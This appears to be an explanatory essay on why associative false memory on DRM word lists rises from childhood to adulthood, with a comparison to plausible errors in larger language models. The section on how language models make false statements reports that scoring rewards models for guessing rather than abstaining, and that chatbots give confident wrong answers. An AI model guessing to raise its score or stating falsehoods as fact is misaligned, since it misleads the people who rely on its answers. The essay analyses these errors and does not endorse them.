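# Age-related increases in false memory and plausible errors in larger language models

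## False memories in people and false statements by language models

In a common memory test, an experimenter reads out a list of related words, such as *bed, rest, awake, tired, pillow, blanket*. When the listeners write down what they heard, many include *sleep*, which was not on the list. Psychologists call this error an associative false memory, which means remembering something that was absent because it is related in meaning to things that were present.

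Memory generally becomes more accurate as children grow up. But older children and adults make more false-memory errors than young children on lists of related words, because they know more about how the words are related. Psychologists call this increase with age a developmental reversal. The mistakes of language models, the computer programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, might change in a similar way as the models get larger, because larger models hold more knowledge than smaller ones.

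### The word-list test

The test goes back to the psychologist J. Deese, who in 1959 studied when people would recall words from outside a list. He built 36 lists, each from the twelve words that people most readily associate with one word he left out. The list for *needle* was *thread, pin, eye, sewing, sharp, point, pricked, thimble, haystack, pain, hurt, injection*. Other researchers largely overlooked his report until Roediger and McDermott (1995) used his best lists in *Creating False Memories*. The procedure is now named after all three researchers and is usually called DRM. A DRM list is the set of related words, and the critical lure is the omitted word they are all associated with. Stadler, Roediger and McDermott, in *Norms for word lists that create false memories*, later measured how strongly each of 36 such lists elicits false memories of its critical lure.

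Roediger and McDermott's first experiment tested memory in the two standard ways, recall and recognition. Thirty-six undergraduates heard six lists of twelve words, at about one word every 1.5 seconds. After each list they took a recall test, in which a person has to produce the words unaided. They had two and a half minutes to write down every word they could remember, and were told not to guess. After the last list they took a recognition test, in which a person looks at words and judges whether each one was on a list. Of the 42 words on this test, 12 came from the lists. The other 30 were the six critical lures, 12 words weakly related to the lists (*couch* and *floor* for the *chair* list) and 12 unrelated words. The students rated each word from 1 (sure it was new) to 4 (sure it was on a list).

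The test includes unrelated words to distinguish a specific mistake from a tendency to say yes to everything. Someone who says yes to everything will accept both *sleep* and *books*, while someone making the more specific mistake will accept *sleep* but reject *books*. In a second experiment, Roediger and McDermott also asked people whether they could mentally relive hearing a word or merely knew that it had been there.

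*The Trajectory of Targets and Critical Lures in the Deese/Roediger–McDermott Paradigm* (Coburn, Dogra and colleagues, 2021) calls forgetting a word, such as *blanket*, an error of omission and adding one, such as *sleep*, an error of commission. A person can make fewer errors of one kind and more of the other, so "better memory" is too vague for comparing a child with an adult.

Psychologists also distinguish verbatim memory, which is memory for exact items or wording, from gist memory, which is memory for the meaning that items share. Rosendaul, Su and Ceci (2023), in *Normative developmental vs. reverse developmental trends in memory distortion*, give the example of someone who had a Coke at lunch. The person's verbatim memory is of a Coke, and their gist memory is of a cold, fizzy drink, a description that fits a Sprite equally well.

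### Spontaneous and suggested false memories

The experimenter chose words that invite the error, but nobody told the listeners that *sleep* was on the list. Otgaar, Howe and colleagues (2016), in *The Malleability of Developmental Trends in Neutral and Negative Memory Illusions*, call a false memory spontaneous when it arises without outside pressure, from a person's own store of related knowledge. Coburn and colleagues give the everyday example of a shopper who forgets a partner's list of fruit, buys oranges and sincerely misremembers that oranges were on it.

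A suggested false memory comes from false information supplied by another person. Researchers usually produce one in the laboratory with the misinformation procedure. People watch an event, for instance a video of an unarmed theft, and an experimenter then tells them something false about it, such as that the thief carried a gun. When they later take a memory test, some of them remember seeing the gun. In other versions, the experimenter describes a childhood event that never happened, or lets witnesses talk to each other and pass on false details.

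Suggestion makes it harder to tell what a wrong answer means. A child who agrees that there was a gun may remember one, or may simply be going along with an adult. Hritz, Royer and colleagues (2015), in *Children's suggestibility research*, count both deliberate lies and suggestions absorbed into memory as false reports. They argue that an interviewer may persuade a lying child to tell the truth, but that no further interviewing can restore the original memory once a suggestion has altered it.

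### Why courts cared about children's memory

Doubts about child witnesses are about as old as scientific psychology. *Who is the Better Eyewitness?* (Otgaar, Howe and colleagues, 2018) begins its short history around 1903, when the German psychologist William Stern advised discarding a young boy's statements because suggestive pressure had probably shaped them. Guy Whipple, the American who wrote the first reviews of the subject, thought children's memories were inherently unreliable, even those of their own lives.

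The more measured form of this view is that false memory declines from childhood to adulthood. Rosendaul and colleagues call this the normative position and say it became the consensus among researchers in the 1970s. It is credible because young children are worse at keeping track of where they learned something and give in more easily to an adult in authority.

The issue matters most in cases of alleged abuse. Hritz and colleagues point out that physical evidence in these cases is often scarce and the child may be the only witness, so misjudging the child's memory can send an innocent person to prison or let an abuser go free. In the McMartin preschool case in the United States, one of several daycare cases of the 1980s and 1990s, hundreds of children allegedly remembered abuse by three teachers after suggestive interviews. In New Jersey, a court convicted a nursery school teacher, Margaret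 Kelly Michaels, on 115 counts that included sexual assault. An appellate court reversed the conviction, partly because the interviews before the trial had been unduly suggestive (Manshel, 1996, *The Child Witness and the Presumption of Authenticity After State v. Michaels*). In *State of New Jersey v. Margaret Kelly Michaels* (1994), the Supreme Court of New Jersey then extended pretrial taint hearings to child witnesses in sexual abuse cases, so that a judge could examine whether questioning had tainted their accounts.

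Some legal systems had rules that treated children's testimony as unreliable. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Children's evidence* describes how judges once had to warn juries that it was dangerous to convict on a child's uncorroborated evidence, even when the court had found the child fit to testify under oath. One child's unsworn testimony also could not corroborate another's, even if the same person had abused both children. All Australian jurisdictions have since abolished the compulsory warning, according to the Commission.

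Brainerd and Reyna (2012), in *Reliability of Children's Testimony in the Era of Developmental Reversals*, describe the belief that children are more prone to false memories as an old legal assumption that experiments since the 1980s had reinforced. According to *Developmental Reversals in False Memory*, which disputes the claim, courts came to treat it as "settled science" that false memories decline with age. Much of the evidence for this decline came from experiments in which somebody supplied the false detail. With a DRM list, nobody supplies one, and listeners have only the words and what they already know about them.

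### How a language model comes to make false statements

A language model is a program that calculates what is likely to come next in a text. Its developers first train it on an enormous collection of writing. The training software gives the model the beginning of a passage, and the model assigns a probability to every word that could follow. (In practice, it works with fragments of words as well as whole ones.) The software then adjusts the model slightly to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. It repeats this an immense number of times. Developers usually train the model further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. To write an answer, the finished model selects a likely next word, adds it to the text and calculates again.

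The software adjusts a large set of numbers, the model's parameters. Model size is the number of parameters, which ranges from under a billion in small models to hundreds of billions or more in the largest. Developers may also have trained a larger model on more text or given it different later rounds of training, and a comparison that ignores these differences can wrongly attribute their effects to size.

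Language models store many facts in their parameters during training. A model that has processed thousands of passages about France, for example, will give *Paris* a high probability after "The capital of France is". This stored information is called parametric knowledge, to distinguish it from text in the current prompt. When a user pastes in an article and asks about it, the model can take the answer from the text. Otherwise it has to rely on its parameters, like a student in a closed-book exam.

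OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that the training text doesn't label statements as true or false, so the model learns only from examples of fluent language. It learns spelling and closing brackets well this way because they follow consistent patterns, but it learns arbitrary facts poorly when they seldom appear in the text. OpenAI compares the problem to sorting photographs of pets. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs from millions of labelled pictures, but no number of pictures will teach it to work out a pet's birthday from its face. A language model that hasn't learned a person's birthday can still produce a date in the right form. When OpenAI asked a widely used chatbot for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, an OpenAI researcher, the chatbot gave three different dates, all wrong.

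Such an answer is usually called a hallucination, which is a false or ungrounded statement that a model presents as fact. A statement is ungrounded when the model is supposed to rely on a given text and the text does not support the statement. For example, a summary may include a true detail that the original article never mentions. Researchers define hallucination differently, so a hallucination rate is hard to interpret without knowing the definition used. OpenAI defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements", which is reasonable in ordinary use but awkward here, because if every hallucination is plausible by definition, we cannot ask whether larger models make more plausible errors than smaller ones.

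A model can also abstain, meaning that it declines to answer or states that it has no answer, so accuracy alone does not show how many errors it makes. Suppose that two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. If the first gets the remaining 40 wrong, while the second gets 10 wrong and abstains on 30, the first makes four times as many errors with the same accuracy. OpenAI argues that the usual scoring hides this difference and rewards guessing. For example, a guess at a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of scoring a point, while an abstention scores nothing. More knowledge does not necessarily make it easier to judge when to abstain. In OpenAI's example, a small model with no Māori can simply abstain on a question in Māori, whereas a model with some Māori has to judge how reliable its answer would be.

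### Two ways of being wrong

In an invented example, two language models are asked what the fictional Norwegian port of Halvik mainly exported in 1890. The correct answer is ice, but one model answers "bananas" and the other "dried cod". A test that counts errors will score them the same. Anyone with a rough idea of Norway will reject bananas, which could have been picked at random from a list of trade goods, but a well-informed person would have guessed dried cod. Dried cod is a plausible error, a wrong answer that fits what is generally true of the subject, so general knowledge alone does not expose it. This is similar to falsely remembering *sleep* from a list of bedtime words that did not include it.

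We can ask how many wrong answers larger models give when abstentions are counted separately, what kinds of errors these are, and how hard they are to detect. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others.

Plausible errors can make up a larger share of a language model's errors as models grow, even while becoming less frequent. Suppose a small model gives 40 wrong answers to 100 questions, 10 of them plausible, and a larger model gives 16, 8 of them plausible. The plausible share of errors rises from a quarter to a half, but the number of plausible errors per 100 questions falls from 10 to 8.

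A detector is any procedure, automatic or human, meant to distinguish a model's false answers from its true ones. Whether it catches a false answer depends on the information available to it. A historian with Halvik's customs records would immediately recognize the dried cod answer as false, while a reader who knew nothing about Norway might accept even the bananas.

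## The rise of associative false memory from childhood to adulthood

In a developmental reversal on DRM lists, false memory for the critical lure, such as *sleep*, increases with age. Older children and adults produce the lure more often in recall than younger children do, and accept it more often in recognition, the other standard test. The increase runs from about age five, the youngest group in the first experiments, to young adulthood. The term "developmental reversal" doesn't cover changes in old age.

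The rate of associative false memory rises with age, so an adult given the same lists as a five-year-old will falsely remember more of the critical lures. This is a stronger claim than saying that these errors make up a larger share of all mistakes, because their share could grow just because other mistakes became rarer.

### The first experiments with children

In *Are Young Children Susceptible to the False–Memory Illusion?*, Brainerd, Reyna and Forrest (2002) predicted that young children would make fewer errors than the undergraduates Roediger and McDermott had tested on the same lists. The prevailing view, that false memory declines with age, implied that children would make even more. The study consisted of three experiments with 282 participants.

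The prediction that associative false memory rises with age came from fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people store an experience as both verbatim memory and gist memory. If adults falsely remember *sleep* because it fits the gist of the list, then a child has to notice that gist before making the same mistake. A five-year-old who hears *bed*, *rest* and *tired* without connecting them has little reason to think of *sleep*.

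The results fitted the prediction. In recall, five- and seven-year-olds hardly ever produced a critical lure, according to the summary in *Story contexts increase susceptibility to the DRM illusion in 5-year-olds* (Dewhurst, Pursglove and Lewis, 2007). In recognition, the five-year-olds accepted fewer lures than eleven-year-olds and young adults did. The rate was still below the adult level in early adolescence, so the increase continues into the teenage years.

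A child who recalls few words of any kind has few chances to make the error on a recall test, and some children say yes to almost anything on a recognition test. Because the tests have different weaknesses, their agreement is more convincing than either result alone. The finding is also more credible because the researchers predicted it when general opinion was the opposite. But they were testing their own theory, so it mattered whether other laboratories could replicate the result.

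### How widely the finding holds

Other laboratories have found a developmental reversal on DRM lists. Coburn and colleagues, whose 2021 review is mainly about how long DRM memories last, cite nine papers as examples of the many that have observed it, and Brainerd is an author of only two. They did not pool the age differences, so they give no average effect size.

Brainerd, Reyna and Ceci surveyed the theory and the experiments in *Developmental Reversals in False Memory* (2008). They concluded that increases with age are "the rule" when false memories come from connections of meaning among events. Such false memories are common, but other classes, such as suggested false memories, could still decline with age. Otgaar and colleagues note that the increase appears with pictures and with lists of items from a single category, as well as with word lists.

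The 2008 review went further and argued that children's growing ability to connect meanings is both necessary and sufficient to produce the increase. Howe (2008) questioned this explanation in the same journal, in *What is false memory development the development of?*, citing recent studies that challenged a core assumption of fuzzy-trace theory. The 2016 paper by Otgaar and colleagues, which Howe co-wrote, treats the increase itself as well established.

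A more practical objection is that researchers built the standard lists from adults' associations, and a four-year-old may not know some of the words or may associate them with something else. A low rate of false memory would then partly reflect unsuitable material. Carneiro, Albuquerque and Fernandez (2007) addressed this by constructing lists suited to each age. Their first experiment had 320 participants: preschoolers (aged 3–4), second-graders (7–8), preadolescents (11–12) and adults. The age-appropriate lists increased false recall, and even the preschoolers produced a considerable number of false memories, though still fewer than the other groups. Unsuitable words therefore explain only part of the gap between young children and adults in this experiment.

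Not every experiment finds this increase with age. Coburn and colleagues cite research in which younger children given suitable lists resembled older children and adults in their memory for critical lures. Lists also vary widely in strength. In the norms that Stadler and colleagues collected, people falsely recognized between 27 and 84 percent of critical lures, depending on the list. An experiment that uses weak lists will find few false memories at any age, which leaves little room for a difference between ages.

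Something like this may explain the contrary results that another team reported in 2002, the year of Brainerd and colleagues' first DRM experiments. The team found no effect of age on false recognition and, after adjusting for overall recall, more false recall in five- and seven-year-olds than in adults. Dewhurst and colleagues point out that this team used lists of seven words instead of the usual twelve or fifteen, and that its adults had far fewer false memories than those in the other experiments.

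### What happens after a delay

The age gap also depends on when people take the test, because verbatim memory usually fades faster than gist memory. Coburn and colleagues collected 40 articles in which people took the same kind of test on the same lists at least twice. Memory for words that had been on the lists usually dropped steeply over the first two days or so. Memory for critical lures was less predictable, especially in recognition tests, but it tended to last longer. In one of these experiments, McDermott (1996) had adults listen to 24 lists. Right after each list, they recalled a larger proportion of the list words than of the critical lures. Two days later they recalled less of both, but a larger proportion of the lures than of the list words.

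Sometimes false memory even increases between the first test and the second, although nobody has heard the lists again. Researchers call this delayed inflation. A person who has forgotten the exact words but remembers that the list was about bedtime may still accept *sleep* because it fits the theme, and no longer has the best evidence that it wasn't on the list.

If inflation depends on gist, children who seldom extract the gist shouldn't show inflation. Brainerd, Forrest and Karibian (2006), in *Development of the False-Memory Illusion*, tested this idea with children between 6 and 14, some of whom had learning disabilities. They predicted that delayed inflation and five other effects known from adults would be missing both in the youngest children and in the children with learning disabilities, because these groups connect the meanings of listed words differently. The data supported the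 prediction. The results for children with learning disabilities show that getting older does not by itself bring the adult pattern. *Working Memory Beats Age* (2021), a study of children's memory for emotional events, accordingly describes the reversal as a pattern in typically developing children.

In the delayed test described by Coburn and colleagues, six- and eleven-year-olds heard eight lists, followed by either two minutes of free recall or a distracting task. They took a recognition test in the same session and another, of 128 words, two or three days later. Only the eleven-year-olds showed delayed inflation, and they had more false memories at both tests. An earlier experiment by Brainerd, Reyna and Brandse (1995) also found more false memories in eight-year-olds than in five-year-olds, both immediately and a week later.

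The size of the older children's gain is uncertain because Coburn and colleagues also write that false memory declined over the two or three days. That is compatible with inflation only if the two statements refer to different lists or scores. The contrast between the ages is safer to rely on, since Brainerd and colleagues' 2006 paper includes delayed inflation among the adult effects that they expected, based on their theory, to be absent in young children.

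### Correcting for a readiness to say yes

A raw count of accepted lures includes any that a child accepted only because of a general tendency to say yes, which psychologists call response bias. Researchers estimate this bias from how often the same child accepts unrelated words, such as *books*. The simplest correction subtracts that rate from the rate for critical lures.

Suppose that a younger and an older child give these answers on a recognition test. The numbers are invented.

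| Words accepted | Younger child | Older child |
|---|---|---|
| Words from the lists | 60% | 80% |
| Critical lures | 40% | 60% |
| Unrelated words | 30% | 5% |
| Critical lures minus unrelated words | 10 points | 55 points |

In the raw scores, the older child accepts lures one and a half times as often as the younger child. After the correction, the difference is more than fivefold, because the younger child also accepts 30 percent of words unrelated to the list, and that rate alone would account for most of the lures the younger child accepts.

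Subtraction slightly underestimates false memory, because someone who says yes to 30 percent of words regardless would also have said yes to 30 percent of the lures that they falsely remember. If *m* is the proportion of lures that a person falsely remembers and *g* is the proportion of other words that the person accepts regardless, the total rate of acceptance is *m* + (1 − *m*)*g*, so *m* is the difference between the two rates divided by 1 − *g*. The younger child's 10 points then become 14 percent (0.10 divided by 0.70) and the older child's 55 points become 58 percent (0.55 divided by 0.95). The conclusion is the same here, but the size of an age difference depends on the formula.

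Young children are usually more ready than adults to say yes to any word, which raises their raw scores for lures and makes them look more like adults. In an extreme case, a child who accepts half of all words would have the same raw lure score as an adult who accepts half the lures but no unrelated words, although only the adult shows false memory specific to the lures. An uncorrected count is therefore more likely to hide a developmental reversal than to create one.

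The correction can overturn a conclusion, as it did in a study of adults by Lampinen and Schwartz (2000), included in Coburn and colleagues' review. People heard six lists and took a recognition test either immediately or two days later. In the first of two experiments, memory for list words declined more than memory for lures in the raw scores, but this difference disappeared in the corrected scores. Many experiments include unrelated words, but Coburn and colleagues found that not all of them analyse how false recognition of those words changes with delay. Without that analysis, it can be hard to tell whether people accept more lures because their memory has changed or because they are more willing to say yes.

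### Fewer unrelated errors and more related ones

As children get older, they falsely remember more associated words but fewer unrelated ones, so the rise in associative errors does not reflect a general increase in mistakes.

Dewhurst and colleagues measured both in the same children. They recruited sixty children aged five, eight and eleven in Wales and read eight DRM lists to half of them, ten from each age group. (The other half heard the words in stories, which reversed the age difference in lure errors.) Each list had 14 words, read aloud at a rate of one every two seconds. After each list, the experimenter read the 14 words again, mixed with five unrelated words and two lures, the usual critical lure and a strongly associated word held back from the list. The children were told to say yes only if they were certain they had heard the word.

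With these lists, the eight- and eleven-year-olds accepted more lures than the five-year-olds, but the five-year-olds accepted more unrelated words than the eleven-year-olds. A general readiness to say yes can't explain this, since it would have pushed both rates in the same direction. The two older groups did not differ reliably in how many lures they accepted, but with only ten children in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

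The contrast is similar in recall. According to Dewhurst and colleagues, the 2002 experiments found that young children add many words unrelated to the list's theme.

Even young children's errors follow a pattern, though it is often one of sound. Dewhurst and Robinson (2004), in *False Memories in Children*, used a modified DRM test and sorted wrongly recalled words by whether they rhymed with a word on the list, were related to it in meaning, or were unrelated. Five-year-olds added rhyming words (a child who heard *bed* might add *red*) more often than unrelated ones. Eight-year-olds produced all three kinds about equally often, and eleven-year-olds most often added words related in meaning. Because many of the youngest children's errors matched the list in sound, a listener who knew only its topic could have spotted them.

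These comparisons are between kinds of error at each age, so they do not show whether the total number of mistakes rises or falls. The recognition experiment by Dewhurst and colleagues measured the rates separately and found that unrelated errors became less frequent with age and lure errors more frequent. This is the human counterpart of a larger language model making fewer random errors and more plausible ones.

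### True memory and net accuracy

Adults falsely remember more lures than children do, but they don't remember the lists any worse. In the experiment by Dewhurst and colleagues, eleven-year-olds who heard the lists also correctly recognized more of the words than five-year-olds did. True memory and associative false memory rise together, so we need another measure to find out which rises more.

That measure is net accuracy, the share of a person's reported memories that are true. For *T* true memories and *F* false ones, net accuracy is *T* / (*T* + *F*), which equals 1 / (1 + *F*/*T*), so it depends only on the ratio of false to true memories. Net accuracy falls when false memories increase by a larger factor than true ones. Even when false memories become more common, it rises if true memories increase by a larger factor.

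The 2008 review by Brainerd, Reyna and Ceci reports that increases in false memory with age are "sometimes" accompanied by a net decline in accuracy. Whether accuracy declines depends on the test as well as on the memories of the people tested. We can see this by giving the two invented children above two different recognition tests.

The first test uses the proportions from the Welsh experiment. Over eight lists, it contains 112 list words, 16 lures and 40 unrelated words. The younger child accepts about 67 list words, 6 lures and 12 unrelated words, for a net accuracy of 79 percent. The older child accepts about 90 list words, 10 lures and 2 unrelated words, for a net accuracy of 89 percent. The older child is more accurate mainly because the younger one accepts so many unrelated words.

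The second test has 100 list words, 100 lures and no unrelated words. The younger child accepts 60 list words and 40 lures, for a net accuracy of 60 percent, while the older child accepts 80 list words and 60 lures, for 57 percent. The children's memories haven't changed, and the older child still recognizes more of the list words, but now has the lower net accuracy. A test with a larger share of lures related to the theme makes children who understand the theme well look less accurate.

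People decide how many words to report in a recall test, so comparisons of false memory can depend on whether lures are counted per list or as a share of the words reported. Suppose a child recalls three words from each list, an adult recalls six, and both also produce the critical lure on one list in five. Their rates of false memory per list are the same, but lures make up about 6 percent of the child's reported words and only 3 percent of the adult's, because the child reports fewer words. This may be part of why the team that used seven-word lists found more false recall in young children after allowing for overall recall. That result is compatible with the finding that adults produce more lures per list.

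The same arithmetic applies to the adults who recalled a larger proportion of lures than of list words after two days. Each list has a dozen or more real words but only one critical lure, so someone who recalls 40 percent of the lures and 30 percent of the words on twelve-word lists still reports nine true memories for every false one.

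## How greater knowledge produces more false memories

As children grow up, they get better at seeing how words are related, which makes them more likely to think of *sleep* after hearing a list of words about bedtime. They also get better at remembering the exact words they heard, which helps them notice that *sleep* wasn't on the list. Whether false memory rises or falls with age depends on how much each ability improves.

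### From a list of words to a false memory

In fuzzy-trace theory, people store verbatim and gist memories of a list at the same time. Liu and Brainerd (2026) explain in *Evaluating the validity of the simplified conjoint-recognition model* that the verbatim memory includes the context in which a word appeared and even surface features, such as its spelling or font.

When *sleep* comes up on a recognition test, it seems familiar because it fits the gist. To reject it, a person has to remember the actual words well enough to tell that *sleep* was not among them. Liu and Brainerd give the example of someone who rejects *maple* because they remember reading *pine*, *oak* and *willow*. Someone who remembers only the gist has no reason to reject *sleep*. Sometimes the gist is so strong that people seem to remember the moment they heard the word, which researchers call phantom recollection.

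A clear memory of one thing helps rule out another when the two rarely occur together. Someone who clearly remembers having a Coke at lunch can usually rule out a Sprite, because few people order both. But clearly remembering *bed* does not rule out *sleep*, since a list could easily contain both words. To rule out *sleep*, the listener has to remember most of the list, or notice while listening that the most obvious word is missing. This may be one reason even adults with good memories make so many errors on DRM lists.

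Young children can extract some gist, but are less likely than older children to find a theme that runs through a whole list. Liu and Brainerd write that verbatim and gist memory both improve during childhood, but that gist memory improves more slowly and for longer. A teenager's growing ability to find the theme can therefore add more errors than any further gain in verbatim memory prevents.

According to associative-activation theory, people can form a false memory without extracting the theme of a list. Howe, Wimmer and colleagues (2009), in *An Associative-Activation Theory of Children's and Adults' Memory Illusions*, explain that hearing a word activates related concepts in memory, so *bed*, *rest* and *tired* can each directly activate the lure, *sleep*, which isn't on the list. The person later can't tell the activated word from the words on the list. As children get older, they acquire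 more associations, and activation becomes more automatic. Wimmer and Howe compared children aged 5, 7 and 11, and found that older children produced more meaningful associates of a word and produced them more automatically. In an earlier experiment by Howe, children told to forget a list had fewer false memories than children given no instruction, which suggests that children's false memories are less automatic than those of adults. Howe and colleagues also note that lists produce more false memories when their words are more strongly associated with the lure. They take this as evidence for direct activation, but acknowledge that a supporter of fuzzy-trace theory could treat the strength of association as an indirect measure of gist. Otgaar and colleagues note that both theories predict a developmental reversal.

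### A formula for false memory

A simple formula captures the main idea of the fuzzy-trace account:

false memory = *G* × (1 − *V*)

Here *G* is the chance that gist supports the lure and *V* is the chance that verbatim memory rejects it. A person falsely remembers the lure when gist supports it and verbatim memory fails to reject it, which happens with probability 1 − *V*. The formula can also apply to associative-activation theory if *G* is the chance that the list activates the lure.

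The table applies the formula to three invented cases.

| | *G* | *V* | False memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Adult with moderate verbatim memory | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Adult with strong verbatim memory | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

The adult with moderate verbatim memory is twice as likely as the child to use verbatim memory to reject a lure, but still has twice as many false memories because gist supports the lure much more often. The adult with strong verbatim memory understands the lists as well as the first adult, but has fewer false memories than the child.

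A developmental reversal therefore occurs only if *G* grows by a larger factor than 1 − *V* shrinks. Between the child and the adult with moderate verbatim memory, *G* grows by a factor of about 2.7, while 1 − *V* shrinks from 0.80 to 0.60, a factor of 1.3. For the adult with strong verbatim memory, 1 − *V* is 0.20, a quarter of the child's value, which more than cancels the growth in *G*. The two effects balance at a *V* of 0.70, where an adult with the same *G* as the other two adults would have the child's rate of 0.24.

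The formula can also reproduce the finding that delayed inflation occurs in older people but not in young children. Suppose that after two days *V* has fallen to 0.10 for the adult with moderate verbatim memory and to 0.05 for the child, and that *G* has fallen by 0.05 for both. The adult's rate rises from 0.48 to about 0.68, while the child's stays at about 0.24 because *G* was already low.

The formula ignores guessing. It is a special case of one of the models that Liu and Brainerd examine, which researchers use when people have to label each test word as old, similar to an old word, or new. In this model, the chance that a person calls a lure old is:

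(1 − *V*) × *G* × *a* + (1 − *V*) × (1 − *G*) × *b* × *a*

In the second half of the expression, the person has neither verbatim nor gist memory to rely on and guesses, with probability *b*, that the word is either old or similar. In both halves, *a* is the chance of choosing "old" over "similar". Setting *a* to 1 and *b* to 0 gives the simple formula, so that formula leaves out the response bias that can hide an age difference in raw scores.

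Researchers can estimate *V* and *G* separately because participants can answer "similar." A person who remembers hearing *sofa* can correctly label *couch* as similar, while a person who remembers only that the words were about furniture may call it old. Liu and Brainerd describe experiments by Stahl and Klauer that tried to change one kind of memory at a time. Repeating the words on a list improved verbatim memory for those words but did not affect gist memory. Testing *couch* immediately after *sofa* made people more likely to use verbatim memory to reject *couch*, again without affecting gist memory. Including more words from the same category strengthened gist memory.

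These results matter because the formula would explain little if *V* and *G* always rose and fell together. Liu and Brainerd then analysed 176 experimental conditions from 26 articles and concluded that the method validly separates verbatim from gist memory. They also found that the three-way choice makes it harder for people to reject a lure by remembering the actual words, so an estimate of *V* from this test may not apply to an ordinary yes-or-no test.

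### Changing the list

An age difference doesn't by itself show that knowledge causes false memories, because a fourteen-year-old also differs from a six-year-old in attention, schooling and much else. Researchers can't assign children to an age, but they can vary the lists they give to children of each age, as Brainerd and Reyna (2007) did with 6-, 10- and 14-year-olds in *Explaining developmental reversals in false memory*.

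In the study described in the Association for Psychological Science's *New Research Shows Children Less Prone to False Memories than Adults*, the children heard words from categories such as animals, furniture and men's names, mixed with unrelated filler words. After a short break, they judged whether each word on a second list was one they had heard before. The second list combined words from the first list, new words from the same categories and new words unrelated to any they had heard.

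False memory increased with age when the words on the list were related in meaning, but decreased with age when the children could not connect the words by meaning. The falsely remembered words were the same category names and additional category members in both cases.

The increase depends on connections among the words that the children heard. It can't be due to the lures themselves, for instance because older children know those words better, since the lures were the same. It also can't be due to older children saying yes more readily, since that would have increased false memory on both kinds of list. In the formula, *G* can't grow much when the words share no theme, so improvements in *V* reduce false memory. Some false memories can still occur on such lists because single words also have meanings, and hearing *dog* may be enough to make *cat* seem familiar.

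Brainerd and Reyna ran a control experiment that ruled out the possibility that young children are bad at forming relations of any kind among listed words. Young children seem to have difficulty with relations of meaning in particular. *Dissociated developmental trajectories for semantic and phonological false memories* tested 8-, 11- and 13-year-olds on lists related in meaning, such as *bed, rest, wake*, which point to *sleep*, and lists related in sound, such as *pole, bowl, hole*, which point to *roll*. False recognition of *sleep* and other lures related in meaning increased with age, while false recognition of *roll* and other lures related in sound decreased. The two kinds of list had different lures, so this comparison is less controlled than Brainerd and Reyna's, but it makes it unlikely that older children are more easily misled by every kind of similarity.

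Brainerd and Reyna manipulated the list, so their experiment is good evidence that connections in meaning between the words cause false memory to rise with age. It doesn't show what changes in the children. The categories were familiar, and a six-year-old presumably knows that tables and chairs are both furniture. Older children may know more about the categories, or they may just use the same knowledge more quickly and more often.

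### Measuring what children know

Ceci, Papierno and Kulkofsky (2007), in *Representational Constraints on Children's Suggestibility*, tried to measure children's knowledge directly instead of inferring it from their age. They had twelve children, aged four or nine, rate items in groups of three. They then used a statistical method called multidimensional scaling to turn the ratings into a map, on which items lie close together if a child treats them as similar. The straight-line distance between two items measured how far apart they were in meaning. For example, a child who thinks of animals as hunters and hunted might place a lion near a crocodile, while a child who goes by appearance might place them far apart.

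These children and others of the same ages were then given a story that included the items. Rosendaul and colleagues, who include Ceci, say it was about a class trip to a zoo. The experimenters then introduced false information about the story. A suggested item's closeness to the original on the map strongly predicted whether it would mislead a child. According to Rosendaul and colleagues, the older children sometimes had categories that the younger ones lacked, such as predators or arachnids. In those cases, the older children were more likely to report other animals of the same type that had not been in the story.

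This design links errors to particular pairs of items, so it can explain more than an age comparison can. A child who simply goes along with adults should accept a distant substitute about as readily as a close one. But the researchers did not control which categories each child had, and children with richer categories may differ in other ways. A dozen children is also a small sample for maps meant to represent whole age groups. A stronger test would teach the categories to a randomly chosen group of children and compare their errors with those of the rest. The false memories were also suggested by the experimenters, so the results do not directly explain errors on DRM lists.

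Younger children sometimes know more than older ones about a particular subject, such as the characters in their favourite show. Rosendaul and colleagues write that when younger children have more elaborate knowledge than older children, they tend to make more associative errors. This is valuable evidence for the role of knowledge, because if these errors simply increased with age, the older children would make more of them.

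Knowledge helps people remember everyday events that go as expected, but it can also distort their memories of events that don't. Rosendaul and colleagues discuss research in which six-year-olds were more likely than four-year-olds to report correctly that someone had checked their heart with a stethoscope at a medical appointment. The older children knew more about what normally happens at the doctor's, but the same knowledge can lead a child to remember a stethoscope when nobody used one. In another study they describe, six-year-olds remembered thieves who did not fit gender stereotypes more accurately than older children did, because the older children more firmly expected thieves to be men.

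### Adults who know a subject well

Comparing adults who know different amounts about a subject avoids the problem of age almost entirely. In *The Dark Side of Expertise*, Castel, McCabe and colleagues (2007) tested forty undergraduates between 18 and 23 on two lists. One list had eleven animals that are also the names of National Football League teams, such as *dolphins, broncos, falcons* and *bears*, but omitted three others, *eagles, panthers* and *cardinals*. The other list had eleven body parts and omitted *leg, head* and *nose*.

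The students saw each word for one second, with a one-second pause between words. After both lists, they spent ten minutes on an unrelated spatial task and then had four minutes to recall the words. They answered thirty multiple-choice questions about football only after the recall test. The researchers divided the students into two groups of twenty, those who got 18 or more questions right and those who got 17 or fewer.

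The students who knew more about football correctly recalled more of the animal names, but they also falsely recalled more of the three missing ones. The difference between the groups accounted for 36 percent of the variation in correct recall and 14 percent of the variation in false recall. The groups did not differ in either kind of recall on the list of body parts, so the football fans did not have better memories in general, and they were not generally more willing to write down words they were unsure of.

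False recall was slightly more common for body parts than for animals overall. We might expect this if knowledge produces the errors, since every student knows the parts of the body well. However, the lists also differed in other ways.

The experiment has the same basic limitation as the zoo study, because the students were not assigned to be football fans. Fans may have paid more attention to the animal names because they found them interesting. "Expert" also overstates the knowledge of a student who answers 18 out of 30 questions correctly. Each list had only three missing names, so a few extra errors could have affected the result considerably. A fan who realised that all the animals were football teams could also have filled in the list with likely names. Recall alone doesn't show whether fans remembered seeing *eagles* or only thought that it had probably been there.

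The fans may also have remembered the missing names from somewhere else. *The Not-So-Dark Side of Expertise* (Johnson, Simpson and Brady, 2025) discusses the football result as an apparent case of source confusion, in which people remember something but not where they came across it. A fan has seen the name *eagles* many times and may mistake that familiarity for a memory of the list. This differs from inferring the word from the theme, but greater knowledge would increase both kinds of error.

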